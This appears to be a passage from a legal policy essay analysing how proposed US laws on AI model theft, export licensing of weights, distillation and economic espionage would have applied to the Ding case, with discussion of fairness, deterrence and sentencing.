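In December someone at the Shanghai start-up posts the stolen weights online, and thousands of people download them. One is a researcher in Ohio who wants to test whether the model can help design weapons. She is probably safe under trade secret law once the weights are generally known. But if a new offense protected listed models whether or not they were still secret, she could be guilty of possessing one. A journalist who received a copy might have a First Amendment defense, since in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected the broadcast of a recording that someone else had made illegally. But that recording concerned a public dispute, and courts have not settled whether a file of weights counts as speech.

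A developer that publishes its own weights cannot be accused of stealing them, but it could still violate an export license rule, because publishing a file on the internet makes it available abroad. The control that the Commerce Department removed in November avoided this problem by exempting published weights. Without such an exemption, a license rule meant to prevent theft would also limit which models American companies may release openly.

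The distillation bills could also discourage legitimate research. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports Huizenga's bill but wants changes to prevent this. The House text excludes training that the model's owner permits. But as introduced, its definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, not only people in China or Russia. A doctoral student in Paris who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, in breach of the chatbot's terms, would fit the definition. Officials would be unlikely to sanction her, but a cautious university might still stop the project.

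### Ding under a lower mental state

Congress could not apply a new criminal law to Ding retroactively, but his case is useful for testing proposals. One possible reform would require proof only that a thief had reason to know the theft would benefit a foreign government, rather than that he intended or knew it would. This standard would be somewhat like the British test for people who work for a foreign power.

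This would have helped prosecutors but probably would not have changed the result. They would still have had to rely on what Ding knew by April 2023. He knew that China wanted AI computing infrastructure, and a reasonable engineer might have expected the state to gain from a new supplier. But Judge Chhabria did not consider a benefit to China as a country enough. The jury's verdict would have been much more likely to survive if Congress had also replaced "foreign government" with "foreign nation", the phrase in the Espionage Act.

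The danger is that economic espionage has few other elements that protect someone with harmless motives. An engineer moving to a public university in Munich might break company rules by keeping her own design notes, thinking of them only as a record of her work. A prosecutor could argue that the university counts as a foreign instrumentality and that she had reason to know the university would benefit.

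### Ding under a list of protected technology

Congress could instead make it a security offense to steal a trade secret in a listed AI technology, regardless of who benefits. A list that contained only model weights would not have covered Ding, who took none. If the list had included AI chips, network cards and data center software, the security convictions would almost certainly have stood, because it would not have mattered when he became interested in state customers.

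A list of protected technologies would therefore work better than a lower mental state requirement, if officials had chosen the right technologies in advance. Defining what belongs on the list is difficult even for weights. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's June draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". This is reasonably precise, but it covers an email spam filter as well as a frontier model, so a criminal list would also need a test of size or danger.

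A national security offense would treat an employee who moves between two California companies as a national security threat. It could also expose whistleblowers to prosecution. Under the trade secret laws, employees are immune if they confidentially disclose a secret to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. That immunity would not automatically cover a separate security offense, so Congress would have to add it. Otherwise, an employee could risk prison by showing a regulator evidence that a listed model was unsafe.

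### Ding under a license rule

A rule requiring licenses for model weights would not have affected Ding's case. A broader rule covering chip designs and data center software would not have saved the espionage convictions, but it might have given prosecutors another serious charge.

Under such a rule, the crime is sending the technology abroad, not copying it. Because Ding had the documents on his own computer and was about to fly to Beijing when the FBI searched his home, prosecutors could have argued that he was attempting to export them. His state of mind in the spring of 2023 would not have mattered. But his efforts to deceive Google would not have proved that he knew the export was unlawful.

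A license rule can penalize people who have stolen nothing. An engineer might break it by copying weights to her employer's data center in London, or by taking a laptop containing a controlled model to a conference in Toronto. She would not go to prison unless she broke the rule willfully, but the Commerce Department can impose civil fines without proving willfulness. Exemptions for a company's own servers and for temporary travel would remove most of this risk.

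### Ding under the bill before Congress

The Stop PRC bill would probably have changed the result without any of these reforms. Chhabria had already accepted that Ding meant to benefit Zhisuan while uploading the documents, MLex reported, and that intent would have been enough under the bill.

Ding's lawyers could have objected that Zhisuan was not registered until October 2023, so it had no domicile during the uploads. Prosecutors could have answered that the statute's test is whom the theft "will benefit", which can include a company the thief is about to create. They could also have relied on Rongshu, which already existed in Beijing and had offered Ding a job.

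The bill would have produced this result by removing the question that Chhabria thought prosecutors had failed to answer. Ding would still have been an engineer who wanted to get rich from his own start-up, but he would legally have counted as a spy for China because of where he planned to register the company.

### Would the law treat people equally?

An engineer who takes the same file to a private start-up in Berlin would still be an ordinary thief under the Stop PRC bill. Its supporters can reply that the rule depends on the recipient's location, not the thief's ancestry, so a Texan who sold weights to a Shanghai company would be as guilty as a Chinese immigrant who did the same. They can also point out that the Chinese government has sought American technology more aggressively than the German government has.

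In practice, however, people with family and job prospects in China would be affected most. The bill would also make the consequences of any mistaken suspicion more serious. The FBI began investigating Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2018 because it suspected economic espionage and secret participation in a Chinese talent program. AIP reports that these suspicions proved unfounded, but agents continued until they found a possible breach of a NASA funding restriction. Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu in 2021. A broader definition of economic espionage would have given the agents more conduct to investigate without by itself making them more careful.

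A law based on a list of technologies would apply equally to every thief, whatever country he has ties to, but prosecutors would still choose which thefts to charge. Chhabria questioned that kind of choice when he doubted whether they would have pursued Ding if the case had involved another country. Approval by senior officials, which the Justice Department already requires for economic espionage charges, is a partial safeguard. Publishing figures on investigations that ended without charges would be a better safeguard.

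### Deterrence

Reformers also hope that a more serious charge would discourage theft. This is plausible for employees, who usually live in the United States and have a lot to lose. But criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. The way Ding disguised his copying suggests he expected to escape notice. Better monitoring by developers would probably deter someone like him more than adding five years to the maximum sentence.

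An intelligence officer in Beijing has even less reason to care how American law classifies the theft, because his government ordered it and will not hand him over. Companies that might buy or finance stolen technology are easier to deter, since they often want foreign customers and investors. But the US government can already pressure them with sanctions.

### Changing the sentence and keeping the charge

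If less than a year in prison was too little for Ding, Congress can seek tougher penalties without creating a new crime. In January 2013, it told the Sentencing Commission to review the penalties for economic espionage and for sending trade secrets abroad, which led to increases that year.

There is a good case for doing this again, because the owner's loss is a poor measure of the public's loss when a dangerous model is stolen. The Commission could set a minimum offense level for thefts that seriously endanger national security, regardless of who benefits or how much the owner lost. If it chose level 26, the level for many export violations, the recommended term for a first offender would be 51 to 63 months after the usual reduction. That is more than four times Ding's sentence and well within the existing ten-year maximum for theft.

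A judge would decide whether the theft endangered the country, using a lower standard of proof than a jury does, so a thief could spend years in prison for a danger that prosecutors never proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Congress could avoid this by creating an aggravated form of trade secret theft that requires the jury to find that the danger existed. Prosecutors would then need evidence of what the stolen model could do, such as tests of its hacking or weapons abilities. In a case like Ding's, they would have to explain how documents about chips and networks endangered the country when he never built anything with them.

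Either change would cover the engineer in the example without requiring prosecutors to prove what she thought about the Chinese government in March. The assessment of how dangerous the theft was would also not depend on the owner's loss, the buyer's nationality or the start-up's location. Because the underlying crime would still be theft from a company, a foreign court would have less reason to treat it as a political offense.
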